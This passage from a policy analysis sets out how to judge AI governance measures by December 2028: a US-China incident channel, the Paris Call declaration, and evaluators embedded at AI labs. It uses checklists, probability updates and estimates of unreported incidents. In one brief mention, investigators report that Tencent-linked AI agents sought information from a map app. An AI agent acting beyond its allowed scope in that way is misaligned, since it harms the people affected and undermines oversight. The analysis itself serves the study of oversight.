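|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new country signs | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| A government reports a real incident | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

The last column shows that the absence of a common event can be more informative than the event itself. A new signature adds four percentage points, while a year without one subtracts twelve. A declaration's sponsors should therefore give more weight to a year without new signatories than to a new signature.

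Adding up signatures can also mislead. Twelve more states joined the Call for Control in the two months after its launch. If each signature counted as separate evidence of the strength in the table, the estimate would climb from 20 per cent to 84 per cent, higher than a real incident report would raise it. But the twelve states read the same news, and some may have signed because a neighbour did, so treating their signatures as one event, or perhaps two, is safer.

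An incident report is strong evidence that a step is working only if failing steps rarely produce one. A government that knows observers are waiting for a report might send a trivial warning for the publicity. If such reports appeared in 20 per cent of failures, a report would raise the estimated chance that the step is working to only 38 per cent. Observers should therefore give most weight to a warning that is damaging to the sender, such as one that admits a failure nobody else had discovered.

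The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 5 per cent would reach 34 per cent after the original incident report, while the person who began at 20 per cent would reach 71 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly. They should write down their estimates before anything happens, so that neither can decide afterwards that the event proved them right.

### A checklist to December 2028

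The tables below give a first test for each kind of actor, with time counted from 4 December 2026. The events are targets, and some are unlikely.

**By June 2027**

| Actor | Event to look for | Where to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Governments at the Global Dialogue of 3–4 May agree on a format for incident reports | The co-chairs' published summary | They agree only on capacity-building |
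| United States and China | Both publish the same text on who answers the incident channel and which events it covers | The White House and Chinese foreign ministry websites | Each still relies on its own September wording |
| Coalitions of other states | The Paris Call's repository contains test results from at least two companies | The repository itself | It has no opening date by the Swiss summit in June |
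| AI companies | Apollo and METR publish their findings on OpenAI | The evaluators' websites | The reports are late, or the evaluators may not explain what they couldn't see |

Apollo's four months inside OpenAI should end around March, so its reports could appear well before June. Transluce and Goodfire will reveal less to the public. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. If it goes ahead, it will be an early sign that the pilots are growing.

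In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Readers can check each published assessment for all three. An assessment without them may still be accurate, but it will be harder for outsiders to judge.

A reassuring report would not show that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. If a company could have blocked a critical report but didn't, that is good evidence about the company's conduct, even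 when the report leaves the model's behaviour uncertain.

**By December 2027**

| Actor | Event to look for | Where to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The General Assembly adopts a negotiating mandate with an end date | The resolution and voting record | 23 November passes with another call to "begin discussions" |
| United States and China | Both confirm that one warned the other of a real incident | Matching public statements | A victim reveals an incident between the two countries about which neither government had sent a warning |
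| Coalitions of other states | The G20 agrees in Manchester on a time limit for reporting incidents | The leaders' declaration | Leaders endorse human control but accept no duty |
| AI companies | A second company gives an evaluator the access that METR has at Anthropic | The evaluator's own account of its access | OpenAI's pilots end and nothing replaces them |

The United States and China may warn each other about a problem with an AI system without anyone outside the two governments learning of it. Confidentiality makes officials willing to share warnings, but it also hides the best evidence that the channel between the two governments works. They could jointly publish the total number of warnings and the total number of test calls each year. These totals would not reveal what went wrong or whose system was responsible.

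**By December 2028**

| Actor | Event to look for | Where to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | States adopt a text that puts a named body in charge of checking | UN documents | They extend the talks without deciding whether the rules will bind |
| United States and China | Officials keep answering test calls during a serious dispute | The joint yearly figures | One government suspends the channel in protest |
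| Coalitions of other states | At least three signatories turn a Paris promise into law | National law gazettes | A new declaration replaces the Paris Call |
| AI companies | A company holds back a model because of an evaluator's finding while a rival releases one | The evaluator's report and both release dates | The company reduces access after a rival moves ahead |

Some of the tests have known dates. Macron leaves office in May 2027, so the Paris Call will soon depend on a successor who did not launch it. The American presidential election of November 2028 falls just inside the period. Developers also release new models often enough that at least one embedded evaluator will probably be at work when a competitor takes the lead, though no one can say when that will happen.

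### Three moves in early December 2026

None of the targets is due yet, but the incident channel, the Paris Call and embedded evaluators have already produced some evidence.

| Move | Event | Status on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments announce it | Met |
| Incident channel | Both publish the same text on contacts and incidents | Not met |
| Incident channel | An official makes a test call or sends a warning | Cannot be known |
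| Paris Call | More governments sign | Met |
| Paris Call | The repository opens with comparable results | Not met, judging by public reports |
| Paris Call | Signatories act differently because of it | Cannot be known |
| Embedded evaluators | An evaluator publishes findings about a company that has admitted it | Met, with heavy redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | A second company matches Anthropic's access | Not met |
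| Embedded evaluators | A finding changes a decision about a model | Cannot be known |

**The incident channel** has formal support but no publicly confirmed use so far. Before the Shenzhen summit, the investor Stephen Wu said the real questions were whether the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. No public text has answered either question since. After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi both saw some minimal safeguards as positive. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

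The wider AI talks have passed a modest test, because the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip controls and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up between Trump and Xi, The Straits Times reported. The meeting shows that both leaders wanted to keep talking in November, but it is weak evidence that duty officers would answer a call during a crisis, because no one has confirmed that there are any. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls would show whether they have that habit.

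The number of signatories to the Paris Call has grown, but sources disagree on how many signed at launch. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* repeats the Canadian government's count of six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each as having signed on the launch date. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Sakana AI. The two governments' accounts therefore differ on whether Burnham had signed when he began promoting his own compact.

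Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers shortly before the Bridgetown summit. Macron claimed 18 government leaders and 11 AI leaders on the day, according to dpa-AFX. On these figures, support among governments has either doubled or tripled, while the number of companies, which matters more for testing models, has risen by only one or two.

The wording of the signatories' promises will make it hard to tell whether their conduct has changed. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep that promise by continuing as before. Their promise on shutdown mechanisms is more demanding because it covers models during training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. If an evaluator tested a shutdown on an unreleased model and published the result, the public would have its first clear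 evidence that a signatory was keeping this promise.

Embedding evaluators has gone further than the other moves. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is already public, although that project began before the September pledge. The terms for evaluators have also improved under pressure. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations.

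OpenAI has followed only partway. The three safety researchers it dismissed in October see its November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside assessors had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it. All three are in a dispute with OpenAI, which may bias their account, but the limits on access in the published terms support their main point.

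### Longer lists and weaker texts

Counting signatures can overstate support for international AI governance, because a sponsor can attract more signatories by asking less of them. The Seoul summit's statement, which included work on safety tests, had the support of 27 nations and the European Union. The Paris summit's statement nine months later had about 60 signatories, about twice as many, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift between the two meetings from safety towards "action", meaning the adoption of AI.

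Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement because the text did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that the refusal could show a willingness to defend what the Bletchley summit had begun. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it wants stricter rules, so observers should find out its reasons before counting it as an opponent.

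The remedy is to record what each text requires alongside the number of signatories. A sponsor could note how many of the six parts of a checkable commitment each new version contains. If a text goes from ten signatories and four parts to fifty signatories and one part, outsiders can check much less than before. Growth is more convincing when governments join a text whose wording stays the same or becomes stricter.

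### When fewer incidents is bad news

Suppose developers have 40 serious incidents in one year and report half of them, so the public sees 20. The next year they have 60 and report a quarter, so the public sees 15. Reports have fallen by 25 per cent although incidents have risen by 50 per cent. A government that took the lower number as a success might relax its rules while incidents were rising.

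Companies have reasons to hide incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, outside investigators reported that a group of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways, but that it had found no deliberate targeting.

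Most of the best-known incidents of 2026 came from American companies. This may be because they had more accidents or were more open about them. Some insiders told AFP that Chinese models were not yet sophisticated enough to cause alarm, though Chan thought they could already cause real trouble. Public reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation matters most.

Outsiders can estimate how many incidents companies fail to report by comparing two lists. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year, and independent investigators find 10, of which 4 are also on the companies' list. The companies then seem to be reporting about 40 per cent of incidents, which would put the total at about 50. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

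The estimate is too low if companies mainly report incidents they expect someone else to discover, because the two lists will then overlap more than they would by chance. It is still more useful than the companies' figure alone. It is also a fairer way to judge a new reporting duty, which should raise the number of reports in its first year if it works. The duty's sponsors should say so beforehand, so that nobody mistakes the rise for failure.

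### Would it have happened anyway?

Outside testing was spreading before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that the two companies published the results of tests on each other's public models in August 2025. Each had relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test the models properly. Outside testing would therefore probably increase from 2025 to 2027 even if Amodei had never written his essay.

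Several steps now overlap, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a change. If OpenAI and Anthropic report incidents faster next year, the Paris Call's sponsors may take credit for an improvement caused by New York's 72-hour rule, which takes effect in January. Altman's pledge on evaluators was fairly clearly a response to Amodei's essay, published the same day, but it is much less clear whether that pledge or the White House accord led to OpenAI's agreements two months later.

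Comparing companies that signed an agreement with companies that did not can help show whether the agreement made a difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. Suppose the share of serious incidents reported within three days rises from 40 to 70 per cent among the signatories and from 40 to 60 per cent among the others. The Paris Call could then account for about 10 of the signatories' 30 percentage points of improvement. New York's law or public alarm might explain the other 20, since the non-signatories improved by that much too.

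Even those 10 points are uncertain. Companies that sign may have been planning to improve anyway, and with only three companies in each group, one bad year at Meta could change the result. The comparison can also understate the effect of a first move, because companies that didn't sign may follow those that did. If Google starts reporting faster because its customers expect what OpenAI offers, the gap between the groups will shrink and the Paris Call will seem less effective, even though bringing Google along was the purpose. An evaluator should therefore ask Google's staff why the company changed, and check whether the change came before or after OpenAI's.

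The regular maritime safety talks between the US and Chinese militaries are a useful comparison for the incident channel. If a dispute over Taiwan interrupts both, the likely cause is the general state of relations. If the maritime talks continue while calls about AI go unanswered, the problem is probably the channel's design or how the two governments see AI.

Sponsors should choose their comparison cases before the results arrive, because by late 2027 it will be easy to find a company or channel to compare against that makes a favoured step look good. They also need to record starting conditions, which for the Paris Call means finding out now how quickly each of the six companies reports an incident.
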